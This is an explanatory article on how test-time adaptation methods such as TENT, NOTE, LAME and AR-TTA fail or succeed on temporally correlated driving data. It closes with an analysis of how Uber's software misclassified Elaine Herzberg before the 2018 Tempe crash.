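A real network has many channels, and its batch-normalisation layers average over positions within each image as well as over images. A batch of car images also contains road, windows and sky, so its variance shrinks less than in the example. But in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021), a network's accuracy on CIFAR10-C still fell below 50% when its new statistics came from a single class. Accuracy stayed high if the last 16 of its 37 normalisation layers kept their training statistics, but keeping them in the first layers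 did not help. A likely reason is that the early layers respond to things like contrast, which image corruption alters for every class, while the later ones respond to features that differ between classes.

Class imbalance can reduce accuracy even when a batch contains more than one class. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that accuracy with batch statistics fell steadily as the test images became more imbalanced. Larger batches do not necessarily help. *TTN* (2023) reports higher error with large batches than with small ones when the test images arrived sorted by class. A batch must span several classes before its average becomes representative, and collecting such a batch on a highway could take a long time.

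### Learning from confident predictions

The other usual step changes γ and β. The best-known method, TENT, comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, and it adjusts these parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 70% car and 30% pedestrian has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20. After each batch, TENT moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. It changes less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the change takes effect from the next batch.

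Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct. Their method, TENT, did well on shuffled images. On the harshest version of CIFAR10-C, an unadapted model had an error of 40.8%, which batch statistics cut to 17.3% and TENT to 14.3%. They also adapted a model from video-game street scenes to the real ones in Cityscapes, which raised the overlap between its output and the true regions from 28.8% to 35.8%.

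Entropy does not depend on whether a prediction is right. Wang and colleagues point out that it can be minimised trivially for a single image by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They guard against this by adapting on whole batches with shared parameters. A change that makes predictions more certain for the cars in a mixed batch but less certain for the pedestrians will not lower the total entropy much, but an all-car batch has no pedestrians to limit such a change.

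The mathematics is easiest with two classes. Let z be the score for "car" minus the score for "pedestrian", and p the resulting probability of "car". Then

∂H/∂z = −z × p × (1 − p)

Reducing the entropy therefore raises a positive z and lowers a negative one. For a car at 70% "car", z is 0.85 and the upward push is 0.18. If the other half of the batch is pedestrians at 70% "pedestrian", their downward pushes cancel the upward ones on any shift that all the objects share. If all 64 objects are cars at 70% "car", every push on that shared shift is upward.

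If the original model gave a pedestrian a 60% probability of being a pedestrian, her z is −0.41. Once the shared shift has risen by more than 0.41, the model will label her a car. If she then appears in a batch, the next update will push her score further toward "car", because that label now has the higher probability.

This calculation holds the normalisation statistics fixed. TENT first normalises each batch with that batch's own statistics, which may already put half the cars on the pedestrian side. The gradients on the shift then largely cancel out, but those on the scale γ add up, so the model becomes more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

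Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* that this failure is hard to notice. They ran entropy minimisation at three learning rates, on batches that each contained a single class. The model collapsed at two of the three rates, but they could not detect this from the entropy curves. They needed the true labels, which a car would not have.

Small differences in training also affected how much accuracy models lost when they adapted. Across seven test scenarios, some shuffled and some not, TENT lowered the average accuracy of one ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from 52.1% to 49.7%. With the same settings, it lowered the accuracy of another ResNet-50, trained slightly differently, from 53.4% to 28.5%. Even if adaptation is safe for one version of a model, it may not be safe for the next.

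Removing batch normalisation would remove the first problem, but a model would still tend to reinforce its own predictions. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) adapted a vision transformer, which normally has no batch normalisation. One copy of the model produced labels for another to learn from. On damaged photographs where 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, the model predicted fewer and fewer classes. With fast adaptation it collapsed in two of three runs and its average error was 86.8%, compared with 47.5% with slow adaptation. Slower learning is a partial safeguard, but the model then takes longer to adjust to a real change, such as the start of a downpour.

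### The test on KITTI

A station wagon with cameras and a laser scanner recorded the KITTI images while driving around the mid-size city of Karlsruhe, according to the KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite. Gong and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained on KITTI images and tested it on frames with synthetic rain. They kept the frames in driving order and cropped each one to its largest object, so the model had to name one object at a time. The classes included cars, vans, pedestrians, cyclists and seated people.

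They compared the unadapted model with four alternatives: batch statistics alone, TENT, Boudiaf and colleagues' output correction LAME, and their own method, NOTE. The spread in the table is the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Method | What changes during the drive | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 12.3% | ±2.3 |
| Batch statistics | Means and variances | 35.4% | ±0.5 |
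| TENT | Means, variances, γ and β | 39.6% | ±0.2 |
| LAME | Output only | 11.3% | ±2.9 |
| NOTE | Running means and variances, γ and β | 10.9% | ±3.6 |

Batch statistics raised the error by 23.1 points, far more than the spread can explain. The entropy step added only 4.2 points, so most of TENT's failure on KITTI came from normalisation. NOTE's error was 1.4 points lower than with no adaptation, a difference smaller than the spread of either result. On this evidence, NOTE avoided the damage, but it is not clear that it improved the model. The unadapted error was only 12.3%, which left little room for improvement.

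The crop makes the test simpler than driving. A pedestrian beside a nearby car drops out of the data because the car is larger, and so do most distant people. The model never had to find an object against the background or decide whether a dim shape was an object, so the test can measure wrong labels, such as "van" for a car, but not missed objects.

Consecutive frames from a drive can repeat the same object as well as the same class. At 10 frames per second, a batch of 64 consecutive frames would cover 6.4 seconds, and a single car ahead could appear in all of them. Showing one car in the same light, the batch would vary even less than one with 64 different cars. So the KITTI result does not show how much of the damage came from runs of one class and how much from near-copies of one object.

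### The same photographs in two orders

An experiment on CIFAR10-C isolates the effect of image order more cleanly. The photographs are divided equally among ten classes, and neighbouring photographs need not show the same object. Gong and colleagues tested the methods on the photographs once in shuffled order and once in an artificial order that tended to group images of the same class together.

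To make the stream, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. Imagine cutting the stream into K consecutive stretches. For each class, the procedure draws K shares, q₁ to q_K, with a probability density proportional to

q₁^(δ−1) × q₂^(δ−1) × … × q_K^(δ−1)

and puts that fraction of the class's images into each stretch. A large δ makes the shares nearly equal, so every stretch contains all the classes. A small δ puts most of a class into one or two stretches.

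The strength of the effect can be measured by the chance that two randomly chosen images of the same class fall in the same stretch, which is (1 + δ) / (1 + Kδ). With ten stretches (K = 10), this chance is 11% at δ = 10, close to the 10% for a perfectly even spread, and 55% at δ = 0.1. Changing δ therefore changes the temporal correlation but not the images or the overall class shares.

| Method | Error in correlated order | Error in shuffled order |
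|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Batch statistics | 73.4% | 21.6% |
| TENT | 76.4% | 18.8% |
| LAME | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| NOTE | 21.1% | 20.1% |

The unadapted model handles each image separately, so the order of the images doesn't affect its error. TENT more than halved that error on shuffled images but nearly doubled it on correlated ones, bringing it close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The images and the overall mix of labels were the same in both orders, so neither a change in the images nor label shift across the whole stream can explain the 57.6-point gap between TENT's two results.

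The damage was smaller with 100 classes than with ten. On CIFAR100-C, TENT reduced the error from 66.6% to 40.3% in shuffled order, but in correlated order the error was 66.9%, about the same as without adaptation.

These artificial streams are useful for testing a mechanism, but they do not closely resemble a real drive. In the streams, a run of one class can be followed by any other class, and all ten classes are equally common overall. On a real drive, a car may meet highway traffic for an hour and then a mixture of cars and pedestrians, with cars common throughout. The effect measured on CIFAR10-C therefore cannot be assumed to be the same size when a car moves from highway to city.

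### LAME's correction of the output

LAME leaves every parameter alone. It takes the model's probabilities for a batch and adjusts them so that objects with similar features tend to get the same label. Each round of the calculation gives object i a new probability for class k, proportional to

q(k | x_i) × exp(Σ_j w_ij × z_jk)

where q(k | x_i) is the model's original probability, z_jk is the current probability of class k for another object j in the batch, and w_ij measures how similar the features of the two objects are. The method repeats this until the probabilities settle.

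Suppose the model sees a car in heavy rain and assigns 45% to "car" and 55% to "pedestrian". Three other objects in the batch are clearly cars, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to this one. These similarities add up to an exponent of 1.5 for "car", which multiplies its 45% by e^1.5, or about 4.5. After rescaling, the probability of "car" is 79%.

Repetition helps LAME because consecutive frames usually do show the same thing. Boudiaf and colleagues found an average gain of 6.7 points in their unshuffled tests, two of which used video. When images are shuffled, neighbouring ones don't provide this information, and on CIFAR10-C LAME did slightly worse than no adaptation. In driving, LAME could also relabel a dimly visible pedestrian as a car if her features resemble those of the surrounding cars. That change would not carry over to the next batch, because LAME keeps nothing between batches.

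### How NOTE works

NOTE does change the model, but it has two safeguards against a run of one class.

The first is instance-aware batch normalisation. It starts from running means and variances that change slowly over the drive, and departs from them only when an image is clearly unusual. For each channel, it compares the mean over the L positions in that one image, m, with the running mean μ̄. Some difference would arise by chance, and its typical size is σ̄/√L, where σ̄ is the running standard deviation. The layer ignores differences up to α times this size and corrects only for the excess:

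μ̂ = μ̄ + ψ(m − μ̄), with a threshold of λ = α × σ̄/√L

The function ψ(d) is d − λ if d is above λ, d + λ if d is below −λ, and zero in between. The layer corrects the variance by a similar rule. With α at zero, the layer would use each image's own statistics, and with a very large α it would behave like ordinary batch normalisation.

In the earlier example, a balanced mix had a running mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If a channel has 49 positions and α is 4, the threshold is 4/7, or 0.57. A car whose readings average 0 is 1 below the running mean. That exceeds the threshold by 0.43, so the layer lowers the mean by 0.43, to 0.57. The car comes out at −0.57, which is closer to the boundary than the −1 it would get without this adjustment but still on the correct side. It gets the same value whether the objects around it are cars or pedestrians.

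NOTE needs a model that was trained with these layers, so engineers cannot simply switch it on in an existing model that lacks them. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) confirms that the layers help with unbalanced batches but describes them as highly sensitive to the choice of α, which conflicts with Gong and colleagues' account.

The other safeguard is prediction-balanced reservoir sampling, a small memory of recent images from which the model adapts. It resembles the replay of stored examples in labelled training, except that NOTE has to sort the images by predicted class. With room for 64 images, it works as follows:

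1. The model predicts the class of a new image and adds one to its running count for that class.
2. If the memory has space, the image goes in.
3. If the memory is full and the predicted class is not the one with the most stored images, the new image replaces a random image from the largest class.
4. If the predicted class is already the largest, the new image enters with a probability equal to the number stored for that class divided by the number met so far. It then replaces a random image of the same class.

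If the memory holds 50 cars, 10 trucks and 4 pedestrians, a new pedestrian replaces a random car. If the model has labelled 2,000 objects as cars so far, a new car has a 50 in 2,000 chance, or 2.5%, of replacing another car. The stored cars therefore come from the whole drive, and a truck or car that stays in view for minutes cannot replace the stored pedestrians.

After every 64 new images, NOTE moves the running means and variances slightly towards those of the images stored in its memory, then adjusts γ and β to minimise the entropy of its predictions on the stored images. In Gong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10-C, each safeguard reduced the error on its own, and combining them reduced it most.

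The memory can only balance what the model has encountered and recognised. If a drive begins on a highway, the memory may contain no pedestrians when the car reaches the city. If the model labels the first pedestrians as cars, the memory will treat them as cars, and each will have only a small chance of being stored. Pedestrians stored on an earlier city street would remain in the memory through a long stretch of highway, but the model would be using the same few images at every update, perhaps all of one person.

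### Which road users the errors fell on

Gong and colleagues' main KITTI table gives a single error rate for all classes and all roads, so it cannot show whether a model that adapts to the highway then misses pedestrians in the city.

Many of the errors seem to have fallen on cars. If cars were the main class and all other classes together made up a share s of the stream, misclassifying every one of those other objects would produce an error rate of only s. The total error rate with batch statistics was 35.4%, so misclassified cars must have made up at least 35.4% − s of the stream.

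| Share of other classes (s) | Misclassified cars, as a share of the stream | As a share of all cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least 25.4% | At least 28% |
| 20% | At least 15.4% | At least 19% |
| 30% | At least 5.4% | At least 8% |

The model may have misclassified some of these cars before adaptation too. Even if all of the unadapted model's errors were on cars, errors on cars would have increased by at least 23.1% − s of the stream, or 3.1% when s is 20%. If s is above 23.1%, the totals don't prove that errors on cars increased, and if s is above 35.4%, they don't prove that the adapted model misclassified any cars.

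These are minimums, and they don't show how many of the errors involve classes other than cars. In a stream of 1,000 objects, 200 of which are not cars, 354 errors could all be on cars, or they could be on 154 cars and all 200 other objects, including every pedestrian and cyclist.

Studies that report results by class differ on whether adaptation harms the most common classes or the rare ones. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) computed the new statistics from images of one class and found that the network did very badly on that class, which agrees with the all-car batch in the example above. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) instead reports that when the statistics are a moving average over an unbalanced stream, they come to fit the majority classes. The network then misclassifies the minority classes, which lowers mean class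 accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of computing the statistics. Averages from one batch can amplify slight differences among the cars in it. A moving average is still partly based on earlier images, so the cars stay in a familiar range, but a pedestrian can get extreme values that the later layers never received in training.

When a car drives from a highway into a city, a model that recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch keeps none of the highway statistics after the first city batch. A bias from the highway can last longer only if something persists between batches, such as a moving average or changed parameters. On KITTI, the batch-statistics method kept nothing between batches, yet it caused most of the increase in errors. TENT's changes to γ and β do persist, but they added only 4.2 points, and how those errors were divided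 between cars and other road users is unknown.

To show that adaptation harms pedestrians and cyclists, a study would at least need to report recall for each class before and after adaptation, along with the number of different people and the number of images. KITTI could provide some of this. According to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of datasets, KITTI's statistics are available by street category as well as for the whole collection, so a breakdown by road type is conceivable. Researchers would probably have to rebuild the test stream themselves, because the instructions for Gong and colleagues' public code cover the CIFAR and ImageNet tests but not KITTI.

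A more direct test would insert the same pedestrian images after runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 cars. A frozen classifier that handles each image separately would have the same recall every time. If an adapting model's recall fell as the runs got longer, and recovered when the researchers restored the original parameters, the adaptation would be the cause. The pedestrians should arrive in the same mixed batches each time, so that a drop in recall could not come from the composition of the current batch. Repeating the test with the cars and pedestrians shuffled together would show whether their order mattered or only their numbers.

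## Later tests of adaptation on driving data

The KITTI test used cropped objects, synthetic rain and methods from 2022 or earlier. Later studies have tested newer methods, real changes from day to night, complete detectors and models that plan the car's path. On streams of driving images, methods that recompute their normalisation statistics from each batch have mostly continued to do worse than an unadapted model, but some newer methods do better. The main scores are averages over classes, so they give only indirect evidence about pedestrians and cyclists.

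### Adapting to weather and class mix together

Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, designed a method for streams in which the class mix and the surroundings change at the same time. The method, RoTTA, resembles NOTE. It normalises with slowly changing averages and adapts from a small memory that reserves an equal share for each predicted class. To decide which images to keep, it gives each one a score

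H = 1 / (1 + e^(−A/N)) + U / log C

where A is the image's age in steps, N is the size of the memory, U is the entropy of the model's prediction and C is the number of classes. Images with high scores are the first to go, so the memory favours recent images that the model recognises confidently.

With six classes and room for 64 images, a new image that the model rates 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist scores 0.88. A clear pedestrian (99%) from 64 steps ago scores 0.76. RoTTA favours lower scores, so it would keep the older image over the new one. People who are hard to recognise therefore have less influence on the adaptation.

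RoTTA also runs two copies of the model. A "student" learns from the stored images, and a "teacher", which is a moving average of past students, makes the predictions. Older images count for less in training, so after a long stretch of highway, any images of pedestrians still in the memory would be among the oldest and count least.

RoTTA's tests used streams in which one class at a time dominates. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios*, dropped that assumption. They note that the class mix can change while the surroundings stay the same, as when a car stops at a traffic light. Their method, GRoTTA, first trains the model to treat all classes as equally common, while keeping it close to the original model. It then shifts the output towards the classes in the current batch. This second step could cause a lone pedestrian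 among trucks to be labelled a truck, but it changes only the output, so the bias would not persist in the model when the car enters the city.

Both teams tested their methods on artificial streams of general images, not on driving data. RoTTA's error was at least 5.9 points lower than the best earlier method's on CIFAR10-C and 2.2 points lower on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures. GRoTTA's reported gains on six collections range from 4.5% to 17.5%.

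### Adaptation during the CLAD drives

*AR-TTA* used CLAD's cropped road objects in the order taxis recorded them. The team trained a ResNet50 on the first sequence, about 5,200 objects from one day. The model then adapted to the other five sequences without labels, ten images at a time. These sequences contain 17,092 images and alternate between night and day.

| Method | Day | Night | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
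|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.6 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 57.6 |
| Batch statistics | 72.2 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 48.3 |
| TENT | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 47.6 |
| EATA | 72.2 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 48.4 |
| SAR | 72.2 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 48.3 |
| CoTTA | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 44.8 |
| RMT | 74.5 | 78.4 | 75.3 | 48.8 |
| AR-TTA | 87.8 | 75.7 | 83.7 | 63.1 |

All six existing methods did worse overall than no adaptation. EATA and SAR skip images that seem unreliable, and CoTTA resets randomly chosen parameters to their original values, but these safeguards made little difference. RMT, which uses a teacher model and replays all the original training data, gained 7.2 points at night and lost 12.1 by day. The model had trained on daytime images, so RMT helped when the light was unfamiliar and did harm when there was little to correct.

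The paper does not give accuracy by class. CoTTA's overall accuracy fell by 8.7 points, but its mean class accuracy fell by 12.8, which suggests that accuracy fell more on the less common classes. In CLAD, these are pedestrians, cyclists, trams and tricycles.

The order of the images may not be the main cause of the losses. Statistics from a batch of only ten images are unreliable in any order. In the same study, batch statistics lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 81.3% on CIFAR10.1, a set of everyday photographs chosen to match the training data closely. Using small batches when there is no real shift can therefore lower accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 10.2 on CLAD. The team deliberately left CLAD unshuffled, and so did not directly measure how much the driving order contributed.

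The team's own method, also called AR-TTA, scored 2.4 points above the unadapted model overall and 5.5 points above it in mean class accuracy, with a spread of 3.3 points over three runs. It blends the original normalisation statistics with those of the current batch:

statistics used = (1 − β) × original + β × batch, with β rising towards 1 − e^(−γD)

D measures how far the batch's statistics differ from those the model was using, and γ sets how strongly the method reacts to that difference. Nearly all of the improvement on CLAD came from this blending. A teacher and student with ordinary batch statistics scored 71.1, and adding the blend raised the score to 83.8. The complete method also mixes each incoming image with one of 2,000 stored, labelled images, but this barely changed overall accuracy. TENT, EATA, SAR and CoTTA scored no higher than 72.6 even with a class-balanced memory added.

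The blend depends heavily on γ, which was set to 0.1 for driving images and 10 for CIFAR10-C. At a difference of D = 1, a γ of 0.1 moves the blend towards keeping about 90% of the original statistics, while a γ of 10 moves it towards discarding almost all of them. A car would need a value that worked in both clear weather and fog. A long run of trucks could also raise D, and the method cannot directly distinguish this from a change in the weather.

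### A longer test in simulated weather

Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator to create *SHIFT*, a dataset of scenes with controlled changes in cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the density of vehicles and pedestrians. The AR-TTA team trained a model on its clear daytime scenes. Each method then adapted the model to 14 other combinations of weather and time of day in turn, with 380,667 cropped objects in total.

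| Method | First condition (cloudy day) | Last condition (foggy night) | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 97.9 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| Batch statistics | 89.1 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 69.9 |
| TENT | 89.6 | 77.6 | 82.7 | 57.6 |
| CoTTA | 88.2 | 66.2 | 77.4 | 47.2 |
| RMT | 95.9 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 91.1 |
| AR-TTA | 97.7 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 90.2 |

EATA and SAR scored about the same as batch statistics. RMT and AR-TTA did better than the unadapted model, but both used labelled images from the original training set. Without its memory of those images, AR-TTA scored 92.4 overall and 83.5 in mean class accuracy, below the unadapted model on both measures.

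Comparing the first and last conditions helps to separate the harm done by batch statistics from the harm done by parameter updates. Batch statistics carry nothing over from one batch to the next, and their gap to the unadapted model was 8.8 points in the first condition and 7.2 in the last. TENT and CoTTA also make lasting changes to the model. TENT's gap grew from 8.3 to 13.1 points and CoTTA's from 9.7 to 24.5. The conditions differ, but this pattern suggests that the harm from parameter updates built up over the stream. The KITTI test may have been too short to show much of this buildup.

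Accuracy fell most on the less common classes. TENT lost 10.8 points in overall accuracy but 31.9 in mean class accuracy, and CoTTA lost 16.1 and 42.3 respectively. The study again has no breakdown by class, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from pedestrians and cyclists.

Sun and colleagues had found a more mixed result when they used TENT to label every pixel of the simulated scenes. As a sequence went from day to night, adaptation made the model more accurate at night and less accurate by day. When the sequence returned to daylight, the model did not recover its original daytime accuracy. Labelling pixels may suit TENT better than classifying crops, because a whole street scene contains several classes even when most of the road users are cars.

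Neither experiment isolates the change from highway to city. The gradual sequences in SHIFT go from day to night or from clear weather to rain, fog or cloud, and AR-TTA also divides the data only by weather and time of day. Researchers could test the change directly in the simulator by keeping the weather and light fixed, running a long stretch with almost no pedestrians, then raising the number of pedestrians and measuring recall for each class.

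### Adapting a complete detector

When a detector learns from its own output, a missed pedestrian can become a training error. If the detector draws no box around her, the next update treats that part of the image as background, which makes the detector more likely to miss her again. This cannot happen with a classifier that receives ready-made crops.

In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection with Adaptive Monitoring and Randomized Restoration*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a Faster R-CNN detector on Cityscapes, then adapted it one image at a time. They tested it on 500 Cityscapes images with 12 kinds of artificial damage applied in turn, including blur, snow and fog. The detector averaged 15.1 mAP without adaptation, 14.2 with TENT, 16.0 with CoTTA and 20.8 with their own method, AMROD.

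AMROD has a separate confidence threshold for each class. If the detector's confidence scores for pedestrians fall at dusk, the pedestrian threshold falls too, so the detector can still learn from some of those detections. The threshold stays the same while the detector finds no pedestrians, as on an empty highway. AMROD also pauses adaptation when average confidence changes suddenly, and it resets parameters that seem unimportant to their original values.

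TENT did more damage when the team repeated five of the conditions ten times. Its score in fog fell from 35.8 in the first round to 20.4 in the tenth, while the unadapted detector stayed at 36.1. CoTTA still scored higher than the unadapted detector, averaging 19.1 against 16.4.

These results test only appearance shift, because every condition used the same 500 images, with the same mix of classes. The scores are averages over eight classes, with no separate scores for pedestrians or cyclists. Even after adaptation, the detector was nearly useless in some conditions. In artificial snow, for example, AMROD raised the score from 0.2 to 1.5.

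### How quickly a model can recover

A model that adapts successfully still needs time to do so after each change of road or weather. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) analyses this delay mathematically. Neighbouring items resemble one another, so a batch of B items contains less information than B independent ones. If the dependence between items i steps apart is at most ϱ^i, the batch is worth at least

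B_eff = B / C_φ, with C_φ = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

independent items. For a batch of 64, this is 12.8 items when ϱ is 0.25 and only 1.7 when ϱ is 0.81.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of batches needed to recover is proportional to

C_φ / (B × α² × ε)

where ε is the acceptable extra error and α measures how well the training signal, such as lower entropy, agrees with the goal of making fewer errors. Halving α makes recovery take four times as long. If the signal is too misleading, the model may never reach the target.

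Frequent changes add up. If recovery takes τ batches, the share of a drive during which the error is too high is at most

δ + (K + 1) × τ / T

where K is the number of changes, T is the number of batches in the drive and δ is the remaining chance of excessive error after recovery. With nine changes in 1,000 batches and a recovery time of 20 batches, the limit is 20% plus δ. If correlation makes recovery five times slower, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. A visit to a city centre could also end before the model had recovered from the highway.

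The paper's experiments with real images used artificial streams from ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs in 1,000 classes. TENT raised accuracy by 14.7 points when the classes arrived evenly and by 3.6 points under fairly strong correlation. Under the strongest correlation, it lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and the measured α became slightly negative, meaning that lowering the entropy tended to increase the error. Calculating α requires the true labels, so a car could not use it as a warning. The experiments included no driving data and did not separate results by class.

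### Adaptation in end-to-end driving

The most favourable results come from Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. They used nuScenes recordings, in their original order, to test six models that turn sensor data into a planned path. Most of the tests added artificial noise, fog, snow or changes in brightness.

Their method, P²-TTA, combines TENT's entropy signal with a check on the car's movement. It compares the position that the model predicted a moment ago with the position the car actually reached, and it accepts an update only if the update would have made that earlier prediction more accurate. It changes about one parameter in 10,000. (The paper's text gives 0.11% of parameters, but its counts work out at about 0.01%.)

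With severe noise, the average path error of one model, UniAD, rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25. The share of planned paths that led to a collision rose from 0.29% to 0.95% and fell to 0.72% with adaptation. TENT also did slightly better than no adaptation here, at 1.37 metres and 0.94%. One likely reason is that most of these models use layer normalisation, which normalises each input separately, so a run of cars cannot distort the statistics for a whole batch.

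On undamaged images, P²-TTA reduced path error by an average of 1.9% and collisions by 3.4% across five models, with none of the large daytime losses seen on CLAD. However, the team reset each model after every scene, and nuScenes scenes last only 20 seconds, so the test could not reveal a bias that builds up over an hour on the highway.

A more natural test used a change of city instead of added damage. The team trained another model, SparseDrive, only on Boston recordings and tested it in three parts of Singapore. Adaptation reduced path error in all three. In the One-North district, path error fell from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and collisions fell from 0.45% to 0.25%. Path error in Boston was 0.61 metres, so most of the gap remained. Traffic in Singapore also drives on the left, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the class mix.

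The study has no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists. It includes one simulated crossing in which the adapted car slowed earlier for a pedestrian, but one case does not show how often this happens. The movement check may also do little when the model misses a person. If the recorded car passed that person safely, its position matched the expected path, so the check would not detect the error. In one UniAD test, using the movement signal without the entropy signal reduced path error but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. Results also got worse in some scenarios with the full method.

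### Whether cars on the road adapt

All of these experiments used research models. One could object that the failures of TENT and CoTTA do not apply to cars in service, because those cars run frozen models.

Waymo's release procedure supports this objection, but it does not rule out smaller on-board adjustments during a trip, such as recalibrating a sensor. It also covers only one developer, and the support for frozen software at the UN working party does not show that every company freezes its models.

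Developers who use frozen models could still run into the same problem, though more slowly, as they train each new release. If the software that labels some of Waymo's training data missed a person on a highway, the next model could learn to treat her as background, much as a self-training detector would. But the company would have a chance to find the error before release, which it wouldn't have with a car that adapts on the road.

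Freezing a model also leaves its existing weaknesses in place, such as the unadapted model's lower accuracy at night on the CLAD drives.

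## The 2018 Tempe crash and a pedestrian where none was expected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, a wide city road, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

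The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's records. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the class and predicted path that the software assigned to Herzberg at each step.

### The last six seconds

The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h, the speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left, so she had to cross the start of two turning lanes and one through lane before reaching the car's lane. The road was dry and had street lighting.

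| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
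| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, fully in its way |

"Other" meant an unknown object. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software detected an emergency. It then waited one second without braking, as Uber had designed it to do. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

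### How each change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history (the object's earlier positions). The software used the class to infer a likely goal. For example, it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's history. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was moving. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the software used the goal for that class and predicted that she would travel along the lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

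A straight line through two of the approximate positions the system discarded would have predicted the collision while the car was still 74 metres away. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, so she was moving at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would be about 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, which is within the car's lane, about 10 to 14 metres from the kerb.

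An earlier forecast would also have allowed gentler braking. Based on the NTSB's speeds and distances, stopping within those 74 metres would have required a deceleration of about 2.7 m/s². By the time the software recognised the emergency, it would have required about 8.4 m/s², which exceeded Uber's limit of 7 m/s².

### The assumption about crosswalks

The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had built in an expectation about where people cross. A context shortcut, which a model learns from data, can have a similar effect.

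It is unclear how much this assumption contributed to the crash. The missing goal mattered only for objects that the software had classified as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, attributes both the wrong class and the wrong prediction to the lack of a crosswalk. The final report repeats this, but elsewhere it attributes the wrong class to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither report explains how a crosswalk could have affected the classification. If the lack of a crosswalk had no effect on it, the missing goal was a dangerous flaw that did not contribute to this crash, and the bad predictions came from the wrong classes and the lost history.

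A low class prior for pedestrians may also have played a part. Shortly after the crash, about 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of this stretch of Mill Avenue. A one-day count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. Pedestrians were about 0.4% of the traffic, much closer to their share of objects in SODA10M's highway images (0.07% to 3.4%) than in its city street images (about 21%). The comparison is rough because the Mill Avenue figure is a share of traffic, while the SODA10M figures are shares of objects in images.

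But the count covered only about 150 metres of road, and Uber's 18-kilometre test route also went through downtown Tempe. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB does not describe the software's training data or say how often the software recognised other pedestrians. The bicycle may have made Herzberg's outline harder to classify, whatever the share of pedestrians in the training data.

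The crash is evidence that a built-in expectation about pedestrians can be dangerous, but it does not show that a skewed mix of road users caused the error. The car also had not moved from highway to city driving, because Uber's rules for testing this system around Tempe excluded highways.

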